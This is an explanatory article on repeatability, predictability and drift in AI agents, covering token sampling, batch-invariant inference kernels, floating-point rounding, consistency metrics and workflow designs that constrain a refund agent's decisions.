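# Determinism and non-determinism in AI agents: repeatability, predictability and drift

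## What repeatability, predictability and drift mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools and take several steps towards a goal. The model takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. The program turns some of the model's output into actions, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork.

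Most business software gives the same result whenever it receives the same data, and the people who test and audit it depend on that. Agents often give different results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that a developer can run the same test twice without changing anything and see the agent pass and then fail. An agent's behaviour can also drift over weeks or months, so that it handles the same sort of work worse in summer than in spring. Variation between runs and drift have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

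### One run of a refund agent

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in agents, uses the example of an agent that handles refund disputes for an online shop. The probabilities below also come from the tutorial. The agent has tools for looking up an order, issuing a refund, granting a credit and passing the case to a human colleague. A customer writes that a parcel arrived broken and asks for their money back.

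The program first assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, the refund policy, the list of tools and the customer's message. The model reads the prompt as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Suppose there are only four candidates: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate to a person (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

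probability of a token = exp(score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the program picks the next token. At T = 1 the four probabilities come out at 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. (A real model would spell out "look up the order" in several tokens, and two runs would part at the first fragment that differs.)

To choose by sampling, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A draw below 0.637 selects the lookup in the order database, a draw from 0.637 up to 0.839 selects escalation to a person, and the other two options share the rest of the interval. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the lookup's share to 0.869. Raising it to 2 cuts the lookup's share to 0.453 and increases the chance of a flat denial from 0.019 to 0.079. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software normally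 takes the most probable token instead.

The chosen token is added to the prompt and the model computes new scores, repeating until the text forms a complete tool call. The program then executes the call. The database returns the order with its price and delivery date, and this result is added to the prompt for the next step. Eventually the agent issues a refund, hands the case over or refuses. A run is one complete attempt, and its trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what they returned.

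A single early token can therefore matter a good deal. The run that began with an escalation never fetches the order record, so its later steps build on different information. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 coding-agent trajectories and found that repeated runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

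### Deterministic, given which inputs?

A process is deterministic if the same stated inputs and settings always give the same output, and non-deterministic if the output may differ. Calling a process "stochastic" also implies that someone can attach probabilities to the possible outcomes. Machine Learning Mastery's *What Does Stochastic Mean in Machine Learning?* takes this distinction from a textbook on artificial intelligence. The refund agent's choice among four tokens is stochastic because the probabilities can be read. Whether a courier's website will time out during the run is non-deterministic, but probably nobody knows how likely that is.

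An engineer who calls an agent non-deterministic means only that it may behave differently next time. The term has a different meaning in theoretical computer science. A non-deterministic Turing machine is an imaginary computer whose rules permit several next moves at once, and it accepts an input if at least one possible sequence of moves ends in acceptance. The machine makes no random draws, so whether it accepts an input doesn't depend on chance. Theorists use it to classify problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines the class NP as the problems that some computation of such a machine can decide correctly in polynomial time.

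Whether sampling is deterministic, even in the engineer's sense, depends on what counts as an input. Computers rarely use true randomness for sampling. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) explains that they approximate it with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that expands a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. Sampling is deterministic if the seed counts as an input and stochastic if it doesn't. Hydari and Iqbal prove the deterministic case step by step. If two copies of a model have the same weights, prompt and generator state, and their arithmetic is the same, they compute the same probabilities and receive the same draw. They therefore select the same token, which gives them the same prompt for the next step, and so on to the end. Sampling that is random in the ordinary sense can therefore still be repeated exactly.

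Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, but repeated requests often still get different answers, which many users don't expect. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from an AI company, traces most of the remaining differences to the way servers group requests. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds at every step, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. Common servers lack batch invariance, which means that a request's numerical results can depend on how many other requests the server processes with it.

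A server can be deterministic overall but seem non-deterministic to an individual user. Given exactly the same set of requests from all its users, it returns exactly the same answers. But the shop sees only its own request, not the other customers' traffic, so the answers it gets seem to vary for no reason. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much variation can remain at temperature zero. Across ten identically configured runs of a benchmark, one of their coding agents solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of the tasks. Differences in the tools' environment may have contributed to that spread, along with the arithmetic.

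### Same words, same actions, same outcome

Repeatability is how similar an agent's results are across repeated runs under the same conditions. People judge it by whether the text is identical, whether the agent called the same tools in the same order, and whether the outcome was the same. An agent can score very differently on these three measures.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks such as scheduling meetings and searching email. The temperature was 1, and the simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so the differences came from the models. The final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even between runs with identical tool sequences. The tool sequences were much more alike, with an average similarity score of 0.87. To score each pair of runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions,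 deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from one. For example, a refund run that looks up the order and pays would score 0.67 against a run that also checks the policy before paying.

Two runs can have the same tool sequence and still differ in a way that matters to the shop. Both may look up the order and issue a refund, but one refunds $40 and the other $400. Yagubyan measured the details passed to the tools separately and found less agreement than in the tool sequences, 0.69 on a scale where 1 means full overlap. Runs with different sequences can also end in the same refund, for example when one takes an extra step.

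So somebody has to decide which differences count. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) have the operator make this decision explicit before a run by listing the properties of the result that later steps will use. Two results are equivalent if they agree on all of these properties. For the refund agent, the list might contain the amount, the receiving account and the new status of the order. It would not include the wording of the message unless the shop's lawyers treat every message as a commitment.

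Repeating an outcome is also different from getting it right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) computes the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. To measure success and consistency in one number, evaluators use pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. They compare it with pass@k, the probability that at least one run succeeds.

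### A repeatable agent can still surprise its operator

Predictability is how well someone can tell beforehand what the agent will do or whether it will succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all" for humans and other finite predictors. A system can follow fixed laws and still be impossible to forecast, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later. Conversely, parts of a world without such laws could be highly predictable.

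A repeatable agent can still be unpredictable. Suppose the shop's refund agent always gives the same reply to the same prompt. One customer writes the delivery date as 03/04, meaning 3 April, but the agent reads it as 4 March and refuses a valid claim because the return period seems to have expired. The shop can reproduce the mistake and investigate it easily, but nobody there foresaw it. Conversely, a process that isn't repeatable can be predictable over many trials. Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, but in 6,000 throws the number of sixes will almost certainly be within 100 of 1,000. Similarly, if an agent steadily succeeds on 90% of cases, the shop can plan for the number of failures, even though it can't tell in advance whether a particular case will be one of them.

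For that, the operator needs some warning about individual cases. Rabanser and colleagues ask each agent to rate its confidence after every task, then compare the ratings with the results. They check calibration (tasks rated at 80% should succeed about 80% of the time) and discrimination (successes should get higher ratings than failures). Both are necessary. For example, if an agent reports 80% on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, its ratings are perfectly calibrated but don't help the operator choose which refunds a person should check.

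Reliability means dependable performance, and it is broader than repeatability or predictability. Rabanser and colleagues divide it into consistency across runs, robustness to small changes in the task or its surroundings, predictability, and limits on the harm failures cause. For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability, which roughly mean that operators can repair the effects of a failure and keep the system under their control.

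### Where variation enters

A seed controls only the random draws. Hydari and Iqbal group the causes of variation by where they enter the system, from the choice of a token to the databases and websites the agent consults. The table below follows their approach and adds the case of several agents working on shared records.

| Source of variation | What differs between runs | Example in the refund agent | How to hold it fixed |
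|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random draw that selects a token | One run looks up the order, another passes the case to a person | A fixed seed, or temperature zero |
| Numerical differences | Rounding, which can change with server load, hardware and software version | Two nearly tied tokens swap places, even at temperature zero | Batch-invariant serving on fixed hardware and software |
| Tools and environment | What a tool returns | The database shows "in transit" at noon and "delivered" an hour later | Recorded tool results, or a frozen copy of the database |
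| Timing among several agents | The order in which agents read and change shared records | The refund goes out moments before a second agent flags the account for fraud | A fixed order of turns, or a lock on the account |
| Stored state | The memory and retrieved documents that enter the prompt | A note from an earlier dispute appears in one run only | The same saved memory at the start of every run |

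Sampling and rounding cause variation within the call to the model. When the database or memory changes, so does the prompt, and even a perfectly repeatable model may then answer differently. A different answer is often correct, as when a refund agent changes its answer once the parcel has arrived.

### Variation and drift

Drift is a lasting change over time in an agent's behaviour or performance. It differs from variation, but the two can easily look alike. In an invented example, the shop checks 100 cases every fortnight for two refund agents. Agent A has a steady 90% chance of handling a case correctly. Agent B starts at 90% and loses two percentage points each fortnight, ending at 80%.

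| Fortnight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, cases handled correctly | 91 | 87 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 92 |
| Agent B, cases handled correctly | 91 | 87 | 88 | 83 | 83 | 79 |

After a month, A and B have identical records. With 100 cases and a true success rate of 90%, chance typically moves the count by about three each fortnight (the standard deviation is the square root of 100 × 0.9 × 0.1), which is more than B's actual loss per fortnight. The difference shows only in the longer record, where A averages 90 in both halves of the period and B falls from about 89 to about 82. More runs on a single day would give a better estimate of that day's success rate but would not show whether it was rising or falling.

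Drift in this sense includes improvement, though many writers use the word only for decline. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses it that way and proposes three mechanisms: old and irrelevant material accumulates in the prompt; the cases move away from the kind of text the model was trained on; and the agent's own output returns as input, so that small errors or habits reinforce themselves. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) focuses on what an agent stores. Repeated summarising can make a note gradually lose its meaning (semantic drift), a clumsy workaround can become routine (procedural drift), and biases that accumulate in memory can pull the agent away from its original instructions (goal drift).

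An agent can change even when its operator changes nothing. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent model updates and replaced numerical routines among the reasons commercial services do not guarantee identical outputs. The shop's customers and products also change.

Groups of agents can also produce emergent behaviour, which nobody specified and which was not evident from testing each agent separately. For example, suppose the refund agent and a billing agent are each instructed to pass doubtful cases to the other. Both do well in their own tests, but together they may send one customer's complaint back and forth for hours. This can happen on the first day, so it is not necessarily drift.

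A frozen agent's weights, instructions, tools and stored memory change only through a deliberate release, so an agent that relies on a silently updated model is not frozen. A learning agent changes its own memory, skills, workflow or weights as a result of use. Both kinds include agents whose runs repeat and agents whose runs don't.

| | Frozen | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeatable** | A refund agent with fixed weights, greedy token choice and batch-invariant serving, tested on a saved copy of the order database. The same complaint gets the same reply today and next month. | The same agent, except that it writes a note after each closed case. Restoring Monday's notes reproduces Monday's run exactly, but Friday's notes may lead to a different refund. |
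| **Variable** | A refund agent that samples at temperature 1 and clears its memory after each case. Its replies differ from run to run around a stable pattern, so long as its cases stay similar. | A refund agent that samples at temperature 1 and writes its own notes. Its replies differ between runs, and the pattern itself moves as the notes accumulate. |

Some engineers want to make the model exactly repeatable, so that the same request always yields the same tokens. Mandl and colleagues would let the model vary but keep the process around it fixed, so that a result takes effect only after passing a check whose rules stay constant. Others accept variation as part of how these models work, including *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference. Evaluators such as Bjarnason and colleagues measure the variation over many runs. Some people want agents to learn and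 improve through use, while others want to freeze them so that every change comes in a tested release.

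## The case for making a model's output exactly repeatable

Many engineers who run language models regard non-determinism as a software fault. They reason that a model is a long calculation with fixed weights, so the same input should give the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab rejects as "defeatism" programmers' habit of dismissing small numerical differences because their systems are already "probabilistic".

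The most obvious reason to want exact repetition is debugging. Suppose the refund agent denies a valid claim, and an engineer rewrites one sentence of its instructions and runs the case again. If the agent now pays, the new sentence may have helped, or the agent might have paid on a second try anyway. With a repeatable model and saved tool results, only the edit could have changed the outcome. The *Batch Invariance* page in the manual for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, lists debugging first among the feature's uses.

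Exact repeatability would also help auditors. Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that nobody can check a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so an audit has to test whether the declared inputs produce the declared outputs. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, applies the idea to agreements between rival states that limit AI development. An inspector would pick a recorded computation and rerun it. If inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, a cheating operator can hide secret messages or undeclared work in them.

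Researchers also want to reproduce each other's results, and developers want training runs that don't collapse because two programs round numbers differently.

### How a rounding error changes an answer

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits wherever the decimal point falls. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a machine that keeps only three digits. It can store 1,230 and 23.4 exactly, but it rounds their sum, 1,253.4, to 1,250.

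If the same machine adds 1,230, 23.4, 4 and 3 from left to right, rounding each result to the nearest number it can store, it first gets 1,250. Adding 4 gives 1,254, which rounds back to 1,250, and adding 3 gives 1,253, which does the same, so the 4 and the 3 are lost. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1,250 and 7, and their sum of 1,257 rounds to 1,260. The exact total is 1,260.4. Real hardware keeps more digits, in binary, but its totals can also depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

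A language model adds long lists of numbers for every token, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a sum of four numbers, a + b + c + d, on a graphics processor (GPU) with two cores. If only one request is waiting, the software gives each core half the sum so that neither sits idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, both cores have enough to do, so each computes whole sums from left to right. On the three-digit machine, a request that arrived alone would get 1,260, and the same request in a batch of four would get 1,250. In Cankaya's tests, the number of neighbouring requests could change a result, but their content never did.

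Most of these differences have no visible effect, because the leading token is well ahead of the rest. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero the program picks the most probable token, so the first run continued with "know" and the second with "have".

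The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next step, so the two runs are no longer doing the same calculation. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated answers to 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server with other traffic. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately. The final result is often the same anyway. When Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server, the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. For an agent, however, the differing token may be the one that selects a tool.

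### Why concurrent threads are mostly innocent

Thinking Machines Lab disputes a popular explanation for why a model's output varies between runs. According to that explanation, a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and adds their numbers in the order they finish, which changes at random. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and the lab quotes their wording in its rebuttal.

The lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical bits every time, even though the GPU was running many threads and rounding throughout. The order in which cores finish affects the result only if the program uses atomic addition, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The calculations that produce a token typically use none, because programmers have found ways to combine partial sums in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed.

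Next the lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, but each repeated exactly when the lab ran the script again. So the calculation is deterministic for a given batch, and the results vary because the batch varies. Servers without GPUs have the same problem.

Cankaya's experiments largely agree. Two unmodified programs for running models gave identical bits as long as the type of GPU, the software, the number format, the division of work among GPUs and the batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, where the thread explanation is right because one kernel (a small GPU program that carries out one operation) used atomic additions.

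This suggests a low-overhead form of audit. The operator records one extra whole number at each step, the batch size, and an inspector recreates the same conditions. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the results of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. The audit doesn't slow the server, but customers still get varying replies.

### Fixing the order of every sum

Thinking Machines Lab wanted to stop a model's replies from varying. It asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words that introduce Feynman's birthplace. At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct. The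 lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

Three operations needed new kernels, because they add up many numbers for each token.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token, using the average of their squares. The batch-invariant kernel assigns each token to one core, which adds all the squares for that token. Each core handles several tokens in turn when the batch is large, but a small batch has too few tokens to occupy every core. A standard kernel would then split the sums to use the spare cores, while the batch-invariant kernel leaves them idle.

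In matrix multiplication, every number in the result is a sum of products. The kernel divides the result into tiles and gives each tile to one core, so each sum is computed entirely on one core. To suit the batch size, standard libraries change the tile size, the hardware instruction or the way they split the sums. The lab used a single configuration for every size, which made its kernel about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library, with a larger slowdown for very small batches.

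Attention, which combines information from all the earlier tokens, is the hardest operation to make repeatable. Its sums have more terms as the text gets longer, and the server may already hold part of the text in a cache of saved intermediate results. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. The tokens take up five blocks, two of them half full, if the kernel handles the two groups separately, but exactly four if it handles them together, so the order of addition changes. The lab's kernel therefore puts the new tokens into the cache before it starts adding.

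One core would take too long to process a long text, so the kernel has to split the sum across several cores. Standard kernels set the number of pieces to keep the cores busy and cut the text evenly, for example 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece instead. It cuts the same 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, and the cuts fall in the same places however busy the server is.

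The lab timed 1,000 short requests to a smaller model. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version 55, and a version with a better attention kernel 42. The lab had made little effort to optimise the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another open-source program for serving models, built on the lab's kernels and reduced the average slowdown from about 62% to 34%. They still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

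The SGLang developers also made sampling repeatable above temperature zero. Ordinary sampling code can give a request different random numbers when its place in the batch changes. Their version computes those numbers from the request's own seed, so an operator can have varied answers and still reproduce any one of them.

### Stable reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The trainer needs the probability the model gave each token when it wrote it. Developers usually generate the attempts with one program, built for speed, and train with another. The two programs round differently, so the trainer uses slightly wrong probabilities, as though another model had written the text. Xin and colleagues found that a trainer using standard software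 reproduced only between 1% and 48% of the token probabilities exactly.

Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems in three ways. With no correction for the mismatch between the two programs' probabilities, the reward collapsed partway through. Training stayed stable with importance weighting, a standard statistical correction that reweights the training data by the ratio between the two sets of probabilities. It also stayed stable when the lab made the two programs agree to the last bit, which removed the mismatch.

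Making training and inference agree exactly may still be the better option. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* compared training a small model with and without exact agreement over 100 steps. The exact version learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward, but ran 2.4 times slower. With Xin and colleagues' newer software, each training step took at most 18% longer than usual, and the run stayed stable where the standard one collapsed. The Chinese company DeepSeek has adopted the approach for its main models, using batch-invariant kernels in both training and inference with minimal loss of speed, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

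### More digits instead of a fixed order

Yuan and colleagues try to reduce the rounding errors. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores seven binary digits after the leading 1. FP16, also 16-bit, stores ten, and the 32-bit FP32 stores 23. Each extra digit makes rounding errors smaller, so fewer are large enough to reverse a near tie.

Researchers ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-question mathematics contest varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,200 tokens. In FP32, neither varied. On a longer test of 500 problems, more than 90% of that model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Reasoning models were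 affected most, because their answers are long and often reach a point where two tokens are almost equally likely.

FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

Extra precision makes divergence rare even when the hardware changes, which suits researchers who work on different machines. But it still fails 2% of the time, so it isn't enough for an inspector who needs identical bits. Batch invariance gives identical bits, but only on a fixed set-up.

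### One careful customer can slow down everyone

Gond and colleagues accept that some work, such as safety audits and regression tests, needs exact repetition, but they object to slowing down every request to provide it. The server they tested produced 845 tokens a second for ten ordinary requests. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931. When the eleventh request needed a deterministic answer instead, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and output fell to 415.

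Their alternative is to generate quickly and check afterwards:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens for the request in the usual way, in whatever batch is convenient, and holds them back from the customer.
2. It runs the same tokens through the model again in a batch of fixed size, padded with dummy tokens if necessary. Most standard kernels add in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape, so this second calculation is repeatable.
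3. If the two calculations agree on every token, the server releases the text.
4. If they disagree, it keeps the tokens before the disagreement, takes the next token from the repeatable calculation and discards the rest. Generation resumes from there.

After each check, the server also overwrites its cache with the results of the repeatable calculation. Otherwise, small differences could remain in the cache and affect later tokens.

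When one request in eleven had to be deterministic, this server produced 911 tokens a second. More than half of the requests never needed a correction. A mismatch forces the server to redo everything after it, so checking longer stretches of text adds more work. Checking 32 tokens at a time added about 7% to the work of generation, and checking 256 at a time added 46%. But short checks use the GPU inefficiently, so the server checks short stretches from several requests together.

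An agent sends its growing transcript back to the model at every step, and servers normally save time by caching the earlier part. Their prototype cannot reuse this cache between turns, which is a drawback for agents in particular. It also pauses all other requests during each check.

Zhao and colleagues avoid checking by keeping the batch the same shape. Their server processes each prompt separately, then generates in batches padded to a fixed size. For a batch of 32 requests, one generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with padding. *BlockLock* (2026), which also relies on fixed batch shapes, points out that padding a batch to 256 places wastes computation when few requests are active.

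The fastest results so far come from Xin and colleagues, who published in November 2026. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs start to vary with the batch when the server uses the batch size to choose which kernel to run. Their software finds the few values through which the batch affects that choice and fixes them in advance. On two models spread over four GPUs, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times as long for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang.

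The operator has to tune these values for the expected traffic, and values tuned for a different type of work could make the server about four times slower. Retuning can also change the model's answers, because they are guaranteed to repeat only while the values stay the same. Still, the argument that exact repeatability is too expensive has become much weaker since 2025, at least for organisations that run their own servers.

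### A definition, and a server that provably meets it

Batch size is only one of the things a server varies. It may read a long prompt in one go or in chunks, and it may take part of the text from the cache or compute it afresh. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, propose a definition that covers all of this. They fix the model's weights, the number formats and every feature of the hardware and software that can affect the result. Then, for any two requests r₁ and r₂, whatever else the server is doing at the time:

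if r₁ and r₂ have the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, then output(r₁) is a prefix of output(r₂), or output(r₂) is a prefix of output(r₁)

The sampler state includes the seed. The output is a list with one entry per token, containing the token and the model's scores for all possible tokens, down to the last bit. "Prefix" allows for a run that stops early, in which case the shorter list must match the start of the longer one. Two runs that produce identical text still fail the definition if their scores differ. The definition does not require good answers, so a server that returned zeros for every request would pass.

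Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this standard, each with two attention kernels, FA3 and Triton. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched in every comparison. The fourth, SGLang with Triton, matched when the batch or chunks changed, but it matched in only 3 of 384 cases when the server read a text as a prompt instead of generating it token by token. With Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, all four combinations failed every type of test. The table shows how many comparisons matched.

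| Server and attention kernel (Gemma 3 4B) | Different batch | Different chunks | Text read or generated | Cache used or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti, Triton | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

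Gemma's design is part of the explanation. Some of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and whether FA3 applies that window depends on the longest text in the batch. A long request from one customer can therefore change the order of addition for another customer's request.

These failures are less serious than they look, because the tests compare scores, and a tiny difference in a score usually leaves the chosen token unchanged. Qin and colleagues say that the mismatches need not be bugs, since a batch-invariant kernel set-up may still give different results when the server splits a prompt into chunks or reuses its cache. vLLM still labels its mode a beta version, and its list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. An operator should therefore test the exact combination of model, kernel and server that the agent will use.

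Qin and colleagues built a server, Vosti, with a two-part proof. The first part covers the program that schedules requests and manages the cache. It shows that every cached value equals the value the server would get by recomputing the text from the beginning, so the cache can never change a result. In the second part, an automated checker confirms that the GPU kernels perform the same operations in the same order whether they process a token in a batch or alone. The proof then proceeds token by token, as in Hydari and Iqbal's proof for seeded sampling.

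The proof assumes that some things work correctly, including the compiler, the GPU and the translation between the two parts. It also assumes that no number in the attention calculation becomes infinite or undefined, and the server doesn't check this while running. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched.

Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, and it completed a simulated agent workload of four six-turn sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the standard modes of both vLLM and SGLang, and it runs on only one GPU.

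### What can still change

All these guarantees hold only for a fixed set-up. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and the number of GPUs sharing the work. Cankaya found that major updates to the numerical libraries shifted a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. The shop would need the same weights, software and type of GPU to reproduce a March refund decision in September.

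A company that uses a model through a commercial service controls none of these and can't turn on the server's deterministic mode. Thinking Machines Lab reported in September 2025 that such services still gave varying answers at temperature zero.

An agent's tools can still change the prompt, even if only by returning a new timestamp. Engineers can replay saved tool results when they investigate an old case, but an agent at work has to use current ones.

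Exact repetition also holds only for an identical prompt. If a customer adds a comma, the model performs a new calculation, which may reverse a near tie. This limits even the debugging argument. When the engineer rewrites an instruction and the agent then pays the claim, the rewrite caused the change, but perhaps by disturbing a near tie rather than through its meaning. To find out, the engineer would have to try the new instruction on many similar claims.

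## The case for fixing the steps and limiting what the model decides

A company that uses a model through a commercial service can't make the model repeat itself exactly, but it controls the program around the model. Many engineers therefore accept that the model's output will vary and use ordinary code to set the order of steps, the agent's permissions and the checks a result must pass. The model handles only what code does badly, such as working out what a customer is complaining about.

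### Four versions of the refund agent

These designs differ in how much they let the model decide. The table shows the shop's refund agent at four levels of model discretion, with invented details.

| Design | How the refund agent works | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | The customer fills in a form. Code looks up the order, checks the return period, and pays or refuses. There is no model. | The order data, which may change between runs |
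| Fixed workflow with model calls | Code looks up the order. The model labels the complaint "damaged", "late", "wrong item" or "other". Code calculates the refund, and the model writes the reply. | The label on an ambiguous complaint, and therefore the branch the code takes; the wording of the reply |
| Model choosing among approved actions | At each step the model looks up the order, asks a question, proposes a refund or escalates. Code blocks any refund before a lookup and any refund above $100. | The number and order of steps, the amount up to $100, and whether a doubtful case ends in a refund or with a person |
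| Free agent | The model has a goal, the refund policy, and general access to the database, the payment system and email. | Almost everything, including which records the agent changes |

Kharrat and van Leuken, product managers at the software company Salesforce, describe six levels of control for customers who build agents with its Agentforce product. At the first level, the model picks actions from short descriptions. The next four add written instructions, company data, stored variables and actions that run as code. At the sixth, the developer scripts some of the decisions, for example so that the agent always verifies a customer's identity first. Code can rule out other behaviour, whereas an instruction in the prompt only makes the desired behaviour more likely.

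Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, compared a rules-only program with an agent on the real job of downloading breast-scan reports from a laboratory's website. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The rules-only program handled 98.9% of the documents correctly and took 16 seconds per patient. The agent, which used the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, handled 96.5% correctly, took 207 seconds per patient and cost six times as much per report. It missed five reports in the first week and none in the second. The rules-only program missed none in either week, but it made five wrong downloads, which the researchers traced to a bug.

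The agent did not have complete freedom, because it used ordinary code to filter and save the reports. The website's layout stayed the same throughout, so the experiment couldn't test whether an agent can cope when a page changes, which is the main argument for using one.

### From a proposal to a payment

In the two middle designs, the model's output, such as a $40 refund for a broken lamp, is only a proposal until code accepts it.

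The proposal must first fit a typed schema, which lists the fields an output must contain and the kind of value each can hold. The refund schema might require an order number, an amount in figures and one of four reasons, so an amount of "about forty dollars" would fail. Many services enforce the schema as the model writes, by ruling out any token that would break it.

Code then checks the content against the shop's records to confirm that the order exists and belongs to this customer, that the lamp cost at least $40, and that the shop hasn't already refunded it.

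A state machine controls the order of events by defining a set of stages, such as "received", "order found", "refund proposed", "approved" and "paid", and the permitted moves between them. If there is no move from "received" to "paid", the program can't pay before finding the order, whatever the model writes.

A person should also approve some payments before they go through. *Predictable task execution*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends sorting actions by risk and reversibility into those an agent takes alone, those it reports to someone and those that need approval. If every action needs approval, the reviewers become a bottleneck. AWS also recommends giving each agent a single narrow task and only the permissions that task requires, which limits the damage from an unexpected decision.

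Finally, the payment may go through but the confirmation get lost. If the program then tries again, the customer receives $80. The remedy is to make the payment idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key calculated from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the time period. The program sends the same key with every attempt, and a payment service that supports such keys pays at most once. With other services, the program checks whether the first attempt succeeded before it retries, but two attempts close together may still both go through.

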